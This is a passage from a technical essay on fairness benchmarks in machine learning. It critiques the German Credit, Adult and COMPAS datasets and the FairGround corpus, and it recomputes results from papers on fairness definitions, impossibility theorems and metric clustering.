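Choosing age avoids the coding error, but researchers divide the borrowers by age in different ways. Elzayn and Goldin's *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses AIF360's copy of the data and compares people aged 25 to 60 with those who are younger or older. Another common version of the file has a column separating borrowers over 25 from those aged 25 or under. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses four age bands (under 30, 30–40, 40–50 and over 50) and also tests sex and foreign-worker status.

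These choices put the same person in different groups. A 65-year-old borrower falls outside Elzayn and Goldin's age range, but a single cut at 25 puts that borrower in the same group as 30-year-olds. Two papers can therefore report an "age gap on German Credit" with different signs and both be right. The definition may also change between datasets within one paper. For Bank Marketing, which contains records from a Portuguese bank's sales campaign, Elzayn and Goldin compare people over 25 with everyone else.

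### Adult and COMPAS

Adult has better documentation than German Credit. Trained interviewers collected the answers for a US census survey in March 1994, and the Census Bureau designed the original sample to represent the population. Its weak point is the prediction task, because few people need a model that guesses whether somebody earned more than $50,000 in the 1990s. Fabris and colleagues, citing Ding and colleagues, also warn that accuracy and fairness results are very sensitive to the $50,000 cut-off.

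The data also has smaller problems. People tend to under-report their income in household surveys, capital gains are capped at $99,999 to protect the identity of rich respondents, and about 7% of the rows have missing values. Le Quy and colleagues count 45,222 people after dropping those rows.

COMPAS is more recent and its task is realistic. The news organization ProPublica compiled it to audit a commercial tool that scores the risk that defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. ProPublica matched court records to other files by name and date of birth, which produced some mismatches. The official release also contains redundant columns and leaked information about the outcome. No standard procedure deals with all of these problems, so two teams that clean COMPAS can end up with different people in their datasets.

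The most serious problem is the outcome, which records whether police arrested the person again and so misses new offences that led to no arrest. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, they will catch more of its reoffenders, and the labels will be wrong more often for the other group. A model can then have equal true positive rates on the recorded outcomes but unequal rates on actual reoffending. Fairness metrics can't detect this because they treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Bao and colleagues, whom Fabris and colleagues cite, advise researchers not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS.

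### How researchers came to depend on three datasets

Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles on algorithmic fairness published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven major conferences and a set of workshops. They found 226 datasets and wrote a short description of each, with corrections from 79 people who had created or knew the data. More than 100 of the datasets appear in only one article. Adult appears in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

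German Credit therefore appears in about 6% of those articles, compared with 39% of the software-fairness studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo mapped. The two surveys cover different years and kinds of work, but the difference is large enough to suggest that German Credit's faults matter more in software testing than in fairness research generally.

Fabris and colleagues call the underlying problem documentation debt. Either nobody has recorded the facts about a dataset or, as with German Credit, the facts are public but don't reach the people who need them. Researchers also concentrate on the attributes that are easiest to get, according to *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), by Simson, Fabris and Kern, which compares the attributes researchers study with those that anti-discrimination laws protect.

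### FairGround

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical remedy in the FairGround corpus, a Python package that downloads 44 tabular datasets from their original sources and prepares them all by the same rules. The datasets range from 118 rows to more than 3.2 million. The researchers combined the datasets with the available protected attributes to get 136 test scenarios.

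Simson and colleagues found that one name often covers several different files, and they count each file as a separate dataset. This is a sensible way to prevent confusion, but judging by the names in their list, the 44 datasets come from only 22 sources. Four of the datasets are versions of German Credit, including Grömping's, and ten come from Folktables, a newer collection of US census data that Ding and colleagues created to replace Adult. Nearly 60% of the datasets are from the United States.

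By default, the package makes the following choices, all of which the user can change:

- It keeps the columns that researchers usually use, together with the protected attributes and the outcome.
- It fills gaps in numerical columns with the median and gaps in categorical columns with a placeholder.
- It turns each category into a separate yes/no column, and groups the rarer values of any column that has more than 200.
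- When a method needs two groups, it divides people into a majority and a minority. If the user has chosen several protected attributes, it combines them into one.

The last rule needs the most care because the majority is not always the favoured group, and merging several minorities can hide a large gap that affects only one of them.

To test how much the choice of dataset matters, Simson and colleagues ran seven mitigation methods and an unmitigated baseline on all 136 scenarios, with five random splits of each, producing 5,440 models. They measured two kinds of accuracy and two fairness gaps, one in selection rates and one they call the equalized odds difference. Their formula for the second gap compares only true positive rates, so it is actually the absolute equal opportunity difference. Many of the methods' effects were tiny, at 0.01 or less. The ranking of the methods changed between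 scenarios, and none was consistently best. For every method, one of the better predictors of its effect was how accurately the protected attribute can be inferred from the other columns.

On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven methods never came first on either fairness gap. Across the whole corpus, every method came first at least once on the true positive rate gap. A researcher who relied on the usual three datasets could therefore dismiss a method that works well elsewhere. Simson and colleagues describe these results as illustrations of what the corpus can do, and the rankings depend on the default rules above.

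Since few people can run 136 scenarios, the package includes smaller collections chosen so that the methods behave as differently as possible across scenarios. The smallest has five scenarios and contains none of the usual three datasets. A larger one has 22, but three of them are versions of the same thousand German loans and another three come from COMPAS. The three German versions may have been selected because the encoding and the age groups matter a good deal, or only because results on 1,000 rows are noisy. Either way, an average over the 22 scenarios gives the German borrowers extra weight.

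### The case for the old benchmarks

The main argument for keeping the old datasets is that researchers can compare new results with past work. More than a hundred earlier papers report results on Adult, for example, while an unfamiliar dataset has no earlier results to compare with. Fabris and colleagues add that when a dataset is well known, readers at least know that nobody made up the data to suit the method. They also note in favor of all three datasets that the data come from real human processes and that base rates differ between groups, which gives a fairness method a disparity to address.

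German Credit's faults don't affect every use of it. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) presents a method for checking whether the data an algorithm holds about people match their own descriptions of themselves. It uses German Credit because the dataset has one realistic task and a manageable number of features. It treats the age of the data and the oversampling as minor issues for that purpose. That judgment is reasonable, although the paper also praises the dataset's "clear encoding".

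Results on German Credit are often less comparable than they look, because they may come from different files, protected groups and ways of preparing the data. The comparability argument holds only when a researcher repeats an earlier set-up in full. Even then, it supports only comparisons between methods, and Fabris and colleagues recommend scepticism towards any larger claim about the real world. A good compromise is to report one old benchmark for continuity and base the conclusions on data that resemble the intended use. Grömping's version describes the same loans, so it can serve as the old benchmark for studies of age, but not for comparisons by sex.

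### Checks before using a dataset

Most of the faults described here would show up in an afternoon's work with the file and its documentation.

1. Search for corrections to the dataset, and compare its list of codes with a second source. Then count how often each value occurs and ask whether the result is plausible. A German bank with 95% foreign customers should have made somebody suspicious.
2. Find out how people got into the data. If the sampler took extra cases of one outcome, base rates, selection rates and precision won't carry over to the real population.
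3. Establish what event the outcome column records, and which value is favourable. In the 1994 version of German Credit, 1 means good and 2 means bad, so a script that treats the higher number as the better result will reverse every metric.
4. Count the rows before and after cleaning, for each group separately, and compare the totals with published ones. Published totals can be wrong too. Le Quy and colleagues give 649 pupils for both of the Portuguese school datasets in their survey, while FairGround has 395 in one of them.
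5. Calculate each group's base rate, and the accuracy of a model that gives everyone the same answer. If the trained model barely beats that figure, its fairness metrics say little about a model anyone would use.
6. Record the exact file, the definition of each group and the treatment of missing values. Even the corrected German data have more than one release, since *South German Credit Data*, the documentation for an R copy, points to an update from 2020.
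7. Repeat the test with another reasonable definition of the protected group, such as a different age limit. If the gap changes sign, report both results.

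## One loan classifier judged by twenty definitions

In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) collected twenty definitions of fairness and applied them to one model trained on German Credit. Their results show how much the verdict on a model depends on the definition used. They took sex from the faulty 1994 codes, so their "women" include single men. The example therefore illustrates how the metrics are calculated but is not evidence about lending. "Men" and "women" below are the study's labels.

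### The model and the verdicts

The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of an applicant's features by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the applicant is a good credit risk. Verma and Rubin turned the dataset's attributes into 48 features, including those for sex and marital status. They trained the model on 90% of the records and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this for ten splits. A bank using the model would approve applicants whose probability is above a cut-off, so "approved" here means predicted to be a good risk.

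The file contains no single women under the 1994 codes, so Verma and Rubin left out single men too and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. They tested sixteen of the definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Result (men / women) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal selection rates | 0.81 / 0.75 | Fail |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates among people alike in legitimate factors | 0.46 / 0.49 | Pass |
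| Predictive parity | Equal precision | 0.73 / 0.74 | Pass |
| Predictive equality | Equal false positive rates | 0.70 / 0.55 | Fail |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 0.86 / 0.86 | Pass |
| Equalized odds | Both of the previous two | As above | Fail |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | Equal precision, and equal shares of bad risks among the refused | 0.73 / 0.74 and 0.49 / 0.63 | Fail |
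| Overall accuracy equality | Equal shares of correct predictions | 0.68 / 0.71 | Pass |
| Treatment equality | Equal ratios of false negatives to false positives | 0.56 / 0.62 | Fail |
| Calibration | Equal shares of good risks at every score | Varies by score | Partial |
| Well-calibration | The same, with the share equal to the score | Varies by score | Partial |
| Balance for the positive class | Equal average scores for good risks | 0.72 / 0.72 | Pass |
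| Balance for the negative class | Equal average scores for bad risks | 0.61 / 0.52 | Fail |
| Causal discrimination | Same decision after switching sex | 8.8% of decisions changed | Fail |
| Fairness through unawareness | No use of sex in the decision | No decisions changed | Pass |
| Fairness through awareness | Similar predictions for similar people | Up to 8.8% of applicants in violation, depending on the distance used | Fail |

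The model passed six definitions, partly passed two and failed eight. Verma and Rubin set no numerical limit for a pass and decided case by case which differences were minor. The largest difference they passed was 0.03 and the smallest they failed was 0.06.

Some of the eight failures overlap. The model approved 70% of the men who were bad risks but only 55% of the women who were. Because of this gap, it fails predictive equality and therefore equalized odds. It also fails balance for the negative class, because the same pattern appears in the scores before the bank applies a cut-off.

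The model refused 14% of creditworthy applicants of each sex. It did not satisfy conditional use accuracy equality, because 51% of the men it refused were good risks, compared with 37% of the women. Verma and Rubin conclude that the model disadvantages some good male applicants. But this gap is easy to misread, since it arises mainly because the model refused so few of the men who were bad risks.

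Conditional statistical parity is hard to interpret for another reason. It requires equal selection rates within every set of applicants who are alike in the factors the tester considers legitimate, which in this study were credit amount, credit history, employment and age. Verma and Rubin report only one pair of rates, 0.46 and 0.49. These can't be averages over all applicants, because averaging the men's rates over all the men would give 0.81 again. They probably describe one kind of applicant, in which case they don't show whether the rates are equal for the others.

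### Scores and cut-offs

Calibration concerns the score rather than the decision. If a score is calibrated, men and women with the same score are equally likely to be good risks. Well-calibration also requires this probability to equal the score, so 70% of the people who score 0.7 should be good risks.

Verma and Rubin sorted applicants into eleven score bins and reported that the shares of men and women who were good risks matched well only at higher scores. In their printed figures, however, those shares never differ by more than 10 percentage points in the bins from 0.2 upwards. The large gaps are in the bottom two bins, where all of the men were good risks, compared with 50% and 30% of the women. A score near zero should mean an almost certain bad risk, so the 100% figure suggests that those bins held only a few men.

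A perfectly calibrated score doesn't guarantee that the decisions will satisfy the other definitions. Garg and colleagues give an example with 100 people in each of two groups. Everyone scores 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the share of good risks at each score is the same in both groups (40%, 50% and 75%). The groups differ only in how many people get each score. The orange group has 20 people at 0.5 and 40 at 0.75, while the blue group has 40 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.75.

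With a cut-off of 0.49, the bank approves 60 people from each group. That satisfies statistical parity, but precision is 40/60 = 0.67 for orange applicants and 35/60 = 0.58 for blue ones. If the cut-off rises to 0.55 and everyone's score stays the same, the bank approves 40 orange and 20 blue applicants, and precision is 0.75 for both. The model now satisfies predictive parity but fails statistical parity.

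### The base rates behind the results

Verma and Rubin's paper doesn't print the base rates of the two groups, but the other rates determine them. Approved applicants are either good or bad risks, so within each group:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (selection rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

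The base rate is (0.81 − 0.70)/(0.86 − 0.70) = 0.69 for men and (0.75 − 0.55)/(0.86 − 0.55) = 0.65 for women. Multiplying precision by the selection rate and dividing by the true positive rate gives the same two values, so these printed rates are consistent. Allowing for rounding, the base rate is between 0.67 and 0.70 for men and between 0.63 and 0.66 for women.

In the slides for their talk, Verma and Rubin give base rates of 72% for men and 65% for women. The 72% appears to cover all men, including the single men whom the comparison left out. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), which uses the same faulty codes, counts 690 men with 191 defaults and 310 women with 109. These counts give base rates of 72.3% and 64.8%.

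The base rates also show that the model had learned little about the men. It was correct for 68% of them, while approving every man would be correct for about 69%. It did better for women, at 71% correct compared with 65% for approving every woman.

### Why the definitions conflict

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision, the identity from the first loan example implies that their selection rates are in the same ratio as their base rates. In Verma and Rubin's results, the ratio of base rates is 1.07, and a small difference in precision raises the ratio of selection rates to 1.08. So statistical parity fails mostly because a larger share of the men than of the women in this sample were good risks.

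The false positive rates have to differ as well. Rearranging the definitions gives:

false positive rate = true positive rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The first bracket is the odds that a person in the group is a good risk, about 2.2 for men and 1.8 for women. If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.86 and a precision of 0.735, the false positive rates would be 0.68 for men and 0.56 for women. A 0.04 difference in base rates therefore produces a 0.12 difference in false positive rates. The actual gap is 0.15 because precision also differs slightly.

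This conflict is the core of the impossibility result. When base rates differ between groups, no model that approves some good and some bad risks can have equal precision, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Chouldechova published this result for yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published a similar one for scores, showing that well-calibration and both kinds of balance can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, when ProPublica objected to its unequal error rates and its makers replied that its scores were calibrated.

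The result rules out exact equality, but the remaining gap can be small. If the loan model had a true positive rate of 0.86 and a false positive rate of 0.55 for both groups, its precision would be about 0.77 for men and 0.74 for women. That gap is only slightly larger than some that Verma and Rubin counted as satisfying a definition. To achieve those rates, though, the bank would need a model that identifies more of the bad risks among men without refusing more of the good ones, and it may not have the data to build one. In 2023 experiments cited by Elzayn and Goldin, Bell and colleagues found that tolerating small violations can make it possible to satisfy several definitions at once, especially when the model performs well.

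### Combinations that can hold exactly

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, asked which of seven definitions a model can satisfy together: statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, predictive parity, overall accuracy equality, treatment equality and false omission rate parity. The last requires the share of good risks among refused applicants to be the same in every group. They count a combination as possible if it still lets the confusion matrices vary and can be satisfied across a range of unequal base rates, not just at special values.

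They write each definition as an equation in the cells of the two groups' confusion matrices, then solve the equations together. Once the base rates are fixed, only four cells across the two matrices can vary freely, and each independent definition reduces that number by one.

All 21 pairs of definitions can be satisfied together, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three and no set of four can. Seven of the pairs cannot be extended with a third definition. These seven pairs and the five sets of three make up the twelve maximal combinations. *Maximal Fairness* (2023), an earlier version of the work, also reported twelve.

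| Set of three | What it involves when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality | The true and false positive rates must be equal, so decisions are unrelated to outcomes |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality, overall accuracy equality | The model must be right equally often about good and bad risks |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | Any two imply the third, and false positive rates differ |
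| Predictive equality, false omission rate parity, treatment equality | Any two imply the third, and true positive rates differ |
| Predictive parity, false omission rate parity, overall accuracy equality | Only some pairs of base rates allow it |

A combination can therefore be possible but of little practical use. A lender could satisfy the first set by drawing lots, and some other researchers count that set as incompatible for this reason. Defrance and De Bie's results are most useful for working out what a lender would have to give up to satisfy a combination. Suppose the bank demands equal false positive rates and equal precision, one of the seven pairs. If the model approves any bad risks, then with the base rates in Verma and Rubin's study, the men's true positive rate would have to be 0.83 times the women's. Such a model would refuse 17% of creditworthy men even if it approved every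 creditworthy woman.

Defrance and De Bie found a similar problem when they applied the same pair of definitions to COMPAS, where the base rates are 0.43 for white defendants and 0.54 for Black defendants. Satisfying both definitions forces a large difference in accuracy between the groups. Defrance and De Bie argue that the choice of definitions is an ethical one and should not rest on performance, although a severe loss of performance may rule out some combinations.

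### Treatment equality recomputed

One of Verma and Rubin's verdicts looks wrong in light of these combinations. Equal opportunity and predictive parity together imply treatment equality, yet the model passes the first two and fails the third. A small difference in precision could in principle explain this, so the ratio is worth recalculating. True positives cancel out, which means that the base rate isn't needed:

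false negatives ÷ false positives = [(1 − true positive rate) ÷ true positive rate] × [precision ÷ (1 − precision)]

For men the result is (0.14/0.86) × (0.73/0.27) = 0.44, and for women it is (0.14/0.86) × (0.74/0.26) = 0.46, but the printed ratios are 0.56 and 0.62. Rounding can't explain the difference, because any rates that round to the printed ones would give a ratio between 0.41 and 0.47 for men and between 0.43 and 0.50 for women.

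Verma and Rubin may have calculated the ratio separately for each of the ten test sets and then averaged the results. Each set had only about 31 women and a few false positives, so such an average could be far from the overall ratio. They may also have simply made a mistake.

The recalculated gap is 0.02, which would pass by the standard Verma and Rubin applied to other metrics. The count would become seven passes, two partial passes and seven failures. The model would then pass equal opportunity, predictive parity, overall accuracy equality and treatment equality. No model can satisfy all four exactly with these base rates, so it would pass them only because the tester tolerates gaps of up to 0.03.

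### The accounting identity

The impossibility result says that some gap must remain but not how large it will be. Elzayn and Goldin derived an equation for the total. It assumes that the score is globally calibrated, meaning that among all the people with a given score, taking both groups together, the share of good risks equals the score. In that case:

miscalibration within groups + imbalance across groups = mean squared error × (group's share of good risks − its share of bad risks)

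Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcomes at the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores for people with the same outcome. Each difference gets more weight when more people have that score or outcome and when the two groups are more evenly mixed among them. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a good risk and 0 for a bad one. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

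If every gap is zero, the budget must also be zero. Then either the model makes no errors or the group makes up the same share of good risks as of bad ones, which means the base rates are equal. The impossibility result for scores follows directly.

The identity also works for yes-or-no decisions. Each approved applicant gets the overall precision as a score, and each refused applicant gets the share of good risks among all those refused. If we assume equal numbers of men and women, Verma and Rubin's published rates give scores of 0.73 for approved applicants and 0.42 for refused ones, with a mean squared error of 0.206. Men are then 51.6% of the good risks and 46.8% of the bad ones, so the budget is 0.206 × 0.048, or about 0.0098. It is divided among the four gaps as follows.

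| Gap (men minus women) | Size | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | −0.01 | −19% |
| Good risks among the refused | +0.14 | 80% |
| True positive rate | 0.00 | 0% |
| False positive rate | +0.15 | 39% |

If the bank applied a mitigation method that removed the false positive gap but left the mean squared error unchanged, the other gaps would have to grow to keep the total the same. Only a more accurate model, or a population with more similar base rates, would reduce the total.

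Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on COMPAS, Adult, Bank Marketing and German Credit, where they compared age groups instead of men and women. They trained four types of model on a growing number of features, and the measured totals closely followed the equation. They also applied mitigation methods from Fairlearn and AIF360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget.

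Elzayn and Goldin conclude from this that accuracy and fairness are complements in yes-or-no prediction. That holds for the total, but a more accurate model can still have a larger gap on the one metric that a regulator cares about. A small total can also hide large gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as the precision gap partly does in the table. The equation does not include statistical parity.

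The conflict does not always arise when the outcome is a quantity, such as the amount a borrower repays. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model's only input is whether a person is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. If a larger share of one group is in the upper half but the groups are otherwise alike, the predictions are calibrated and balanced for both groups, even though the model is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ.

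### Switching an applicant's sex

The remaining tests compare individuals. To test for causal discrimination, Verma and Rubin copied each test applicant, changed the copy's sex, and ran the model on both. The decision changed for 8.8% of applicants.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the coefficients they print, which are −0.04 for married men, −0.14 for divorced men and −0.08 for women. Switching an applicant between women and either group of men changes the model's sum by at most 0.06, and so the probability by at most 0.015. The decision can therefore change only for people very close to the cut-off. If probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, that would be at most 1.5% of applicants. Switching women to the code for single men, whose coefficient is 0.16, would have a larger effect, but Verma and Rubin don't say whether they did this.

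For fairness through unawareness, Verma and Rubin trained a second model without the features for sex and repeated the test. No decisions changed, which they take as evidence that no other feature acts as a proxy for sex by letting the model infer it. That doesn't follow, because a model that never receives an applicant's sex can't respond to a change in it. The test would miss proxies, just as a flip test would have missed them in Amazon's delivery software.

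A tester can also look for proxies by trying to predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns, and by comparing the groups' selection and error rates under the model trained without that attribute. Verma and Rubin report neither test. All the group rates in their results come from the first model, which used sex, so we don't know whether removing it narrowed any of the gaps between groups.

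Fairness through awareness requires a measure of distance between people, and Verma and Rubin tried two. The first is 0 for applicants who are identical except for sex and 1 for everyone else, which makes the test equivalent to switching each applicant's sex and gives 8.8% again. The second is the age difference divided by 56 years, the largest age difference in the dataset. For this one, they made copies of each applicant that differed only in age and checked whether the two probabilities differed by more than the distance.

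| Age difference | Allowed distance | Average difference in probability | Applicants in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| 10 years | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 15 years | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.8% |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 25 years | 0.45 | 0.3 | 6.7% |

This version of the test does not measure discrimination between men and women. It is also a lenient test of age discrimination, because it allows the probabilities of two otherwise identical people to differ by 0.45 if their ages differ by 25 years. A tester who considered age irrelevant to credit would allow no difference, and the classifier would then fail for nearly everyone. Verma and Rubin warn that the distance needs careful choice.

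### Four definitions that need a causal graph

The last four definitions are causal. Verma and Rubin say that nobody can test an existing classifier against them, so they drew a small causal graph as an illustration and gave no verdicts on the trained model. In the graph, sex influences credit amount and employment length, and both influence the decision. They also assumed that employment length is a proxy for sex, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that the data contained no such proxy.

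- **Counterfactual fairness** requires that the decision not depend on anything sex influences. The graph fails because employment length affects the decision.
- **No unresolved discrimination** permits influence through features that the tester declares acceptable, called resolving attributes. Verma and Rubin accept the credit amount but not employment length, so the graph fails.
- **No proxy discrimination** forbids influence that passes through a proxy. The graph fails because of employment length.
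- **Fair inference** asks the tester to classify each path from sex to the decision as legitimate or illegitimate. Verma and Rubin accept employment length this time, as relevant to credit, but count the path through credit amount as illegitimate, and the graph fails again.

The second and fourth examples treat the same two features in opposite ways. If Verma and Rubin had accepted both features throughout, the graph would have satisfied both definitions without any change to its arrows or the data.

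## Which metrics agree with each other

Verma and Rubin's loan model failed several fairness definitions because of the same gap in false positive rates. A long list of metrics may therefore measure only a few different things. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) examined which metrics testers could leave out, after reviewers challenged the metrics in the group's earlier work. Only 13 of the 60 recent papers they checked used more than five fairness metrics, and the group found no principled argument in the literature for reporting or omitting any particular metric.

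Some metrics always agree because of how they are defined. The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, so the gaps between two groups on these two rates are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Other metrics have different formulas but may still rise and fall together on real data, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

### Grouping 30 metrics by correlation

Majumder and colleagues calculated 30 metrics from AIF360, 26 for predictions and four for datasets. They used seven datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing, and smaller tables of heart patients, school pupils and Titanic passengers. For German Credit they compared men with women, so those results depend on the dataset's faulty sex codes.

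1. They split each dataset into five parts, used each part in turn as test data, and repeated this 20 times, which gave 100 results per dataset. The preprint, *Fair Enough* (2021), had used 25.
2. On each split they trained a plain logistic regression and two models with mitigation. Reweighing gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome are no longer related, and then trains a logistic regression. The Meta Fair Classifier builds a fairness penalty into the training itself.
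3. They calculated the 26 prediction metrics for each model on the test data. The four dataset metrics need no model, so they calculated those with and without reweighing.
4. For each pair of metrics they calculated Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both metrics put the results in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.
5. They converted each correlation into a dissimilarity, 1 − |correlation|. The gaps in true positive and false negative rates have a correlation of −1, so their dissimilarity is 0.
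6. They applied agglomerative clustering, which starts with every metric in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen height leaves a set of clusters.

Majumder and colleagues cut the clustering tree for the prediction metrics at 0.57, because any height between 0.49 and 0.64 gave the same clusters. The result is stable across that range, but metrics in the same cluster may not agree closely. The paper describes the merging rule both as Ward linkage, which keeps the spread within clusters small, and as the average dissimilarity between the members of two clusters. Under the averaging rule, a cut at 0.57 lets two clusters merge when the average absolute correlation between their members is as low as 0.43.

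It is also unclear whether the correlations were calculated within each dataset or across all seven together, since the paper describes both. If the datasets were pooled, two metrics could correlate just because Titanic has large gaps and the school data small ones. A tester with a single dataset couldn't rely on that correlation.

### Seven clusters

Majumder and colleagues judged a value fair if it fell between −0.1 and 0.1 for a metric whose ideal value is 0, or between 0.8 and 1.2 for one whose ideal value is 1. They attribute these ranges to AIF360. The table shows their clusters and their verdicts on German Credit. The last column applies the same ranges to the median values they report for the plain logistic regression.

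| Cluster | Metrics | Published verdicts | Verdicts from the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | False omission rate difference and ratio; error rate difference and ratio | 4 fair | 3 fair, 1 unfair |
| Differential fairness | Average absolute odds difference; differential fairness bias amplification | 2 unfair | 2 unfair |
| Individual fairness | Generalized entropy index; Theil index; coefficient of variation | 3 unfair | 2 fair, 1 unfair |
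| Misclassification (second cluster) | False discovery rate difference and ratio | 2 fair | 1 fair, 1 unfair |
| Group fairness | True positive, false positive and false negative rate differences; false positive and false negative rate ratios; average odds difference; disparate impact ratio; statistical parity difference | 1 fair, 7 unfair | 3 fair, 5 unfair |
| Between-group individual fairness | Six between-group versions of the individual fairness metrics | 6 fair | 6 fair |
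| Intermediate | Selection rate | 1 unfair | 1 unfair |

The false discovery rate is the share of approved applicants who turn out to be bad risks, or 1 minus precision. Differential fairness measures how similar outcome rates are across combinations of protected attributes, and its "bias amplification" version compares the model with the original data.

Across the seven datasets, the share of metrics outside their fair range was 27% for the school data, 50% for German Credit and Bank Marketing, 54% for COMPAS, 58% for Adult, 65% for the heart data and 73% for Titanic. A tester who picked one metric at random would therefore be as likely to find German Credit fair as unfair. Within clusters, the published verdicts mostly match, with median agreement across datasets of 100% in six of the seven clusters.

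Some of that agreement is trivial, because one cluster contains only one metric, the selection rate, and so always agrees with itself. The selection rate isn't a fairness metric here, since it is calculated for all applicants together. Majumder and colleagues give it an ideal value of 0, so a lender would count as fair only if it refused at least 90% of its applicants.

Of the four dataset metrics, the gap and the ratio between groups' base rates cluster together, while a differential fairness metric and consistency each form a separate cluster. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2021), in *The zoo of Fairness metrics in Machine Learning*, define consistency as 1 minus the average difference between a person's decision and the average decision for that person's nearest neighbours. They warn that consistency can equal 1 even when the model uses sex directly, because a man's nearest neighbours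 may all be men.

### Errors in the German Credit column

The preprint marked 11 of the 26 prediction metrics as unfair on German Credit but gave the share as 34% instead of 42%. The published table marks 13 and correctly gives 50%, but the text still gives 34%.

The published table contains another error. It marks the true positive rate difference on German Credit as fair and the false negative rate difference as unfair. Each is the negative of the other in every run, and the fair range is symmetrical around zero, so both must get the same result. The printed medians, −0.077 and 0.076, are both within the fair range. The corresponding medians on COMPAS, −0.263 and 0.183, differ too much in size for both to be correct.

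Applying the fair ranges to the medians changes six of the 26 verdicts on German Credit. The false negative rate difference, the disparate impact ratio (0.842), the generalized entropy index and the Theil index become fair, while the false omission and false discovery rate ratios become unfair, which brings the total back to 11. The same check changes one verdict on COMPAS and two on the heart data. Majumder and colleagues don't explain how they reduced 100 results to one verdict, so a rule other than the median might explain some of these mismatches, but not the contradiction between the true positive and false negative rates.

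For the dataset metrics, the verdicts for German Credit and the heart data appear to be swapped. The table marks German Credit as unfair on base rate difference and base rate ratio and as fair on consistency, but the printed medians (−0.087, 0.856 and 0.636, respectively) imply the opposite for all three. It marks the heart data as fair on the two base rate metrics and unfair on consistency, and those medians also imply the opposite.

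These corrections weaken the case for the clusters. In the published German Credit column, only one of the seven clusters contains both fair and unfair verdicts, but four do when the verdicts are based on the medians.

### One metric per cluster

Majumder and colleagues advise testers to decide what type of fairness they want, find the corresponding cluster of metrics and test one metric from it. One metric is enough only if the others would lead to the same conclusion, and correlation doesn't guarantee that. Two metrics can change together while one is inside its fair range and the other is outside.

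The individual fairness cluster contains an extreme case. Its metrics give each person a benefit of 0 for a wrongful refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrongful approval, and then measure how unequal the benefits are. With the usual exponent of 2, the generalized entropy index is

½ × [average of the squared benefits ÷ (average benefit)² − 1]

Majumder and colleagues define the coefficient of variation as twice the square root of the generalized entropy index, so the two metrics always rank models in the same order (a rank correlation of 1). A model can still count as fair on one and unfair on the other, because the limit for both is 0.1 and the coefficient reaches it when the index is only 0.0025. In the published table, the index is within the limit on four datasets and the coefficient on none.

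None of the metrics in this cluster uses the protected attribute. If wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals are equally common, the index is half the error rate, so a model counts as "fair" if it is wrong about no more than 20% of people.

The large group fairness cluster has the same problem in a less extreme form. On Adult, the false positive rate difference and ratio indicate fairness, while the other six metrics indicate unfairness. A tester who chose the false positive rate difference to represent the cluster would report no unfairness. On the school data, six metrics indicate fairness, but the false negative rate ratio and the disparate impact ratio do not.

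Majumder and colleagues recognize this risk. If a model is fair by some metrics in a cluster and unfair by others, they suggest reporting one of each. A tester has to calculate every metric in the cluster to find out whether the results differ, so clustering doesn't reduce the number of calculations. It can still shorten a report, or reduce the number of goals in a program that searches for a fairer model.

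Ignoring the sign of the correlation can also group metrics that conflict. In the earlier example of calibrated loan scores, raising the cut-off moved the statistical parity difference from 0 to −0.20 and the precision gap from −0.08 to 0. One metric falls as the other rises, so their correlation is −1, their dissimilarity is 0, and a clustering program would put them together.

Majumder and colleagues argue that formulas are a poor guide to which metrics belong together, and metrics with different formulas do sometimes correlate. But they mistakenly write that the true positive rate equals 1 minus the false positive rate, when it equals 1 minus the false negative rate. Checking the formulas would have caught this error. It makes sense to remove exact duplicates by algebra first and use correlations only for the metrics that remain.

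### Insensitive metrics and small scales

Besides clustering the metrics, Majumder and colleagues looked for ones that hardly respond to changes in the data or the model. They calculated each metric's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its 100 results, and treated metrics with small ranges as insensitive. They found the individual fairness and between-group clusters insensitive, and conclude that nobody should criticize a fairness analysis for leaving these metrics out.

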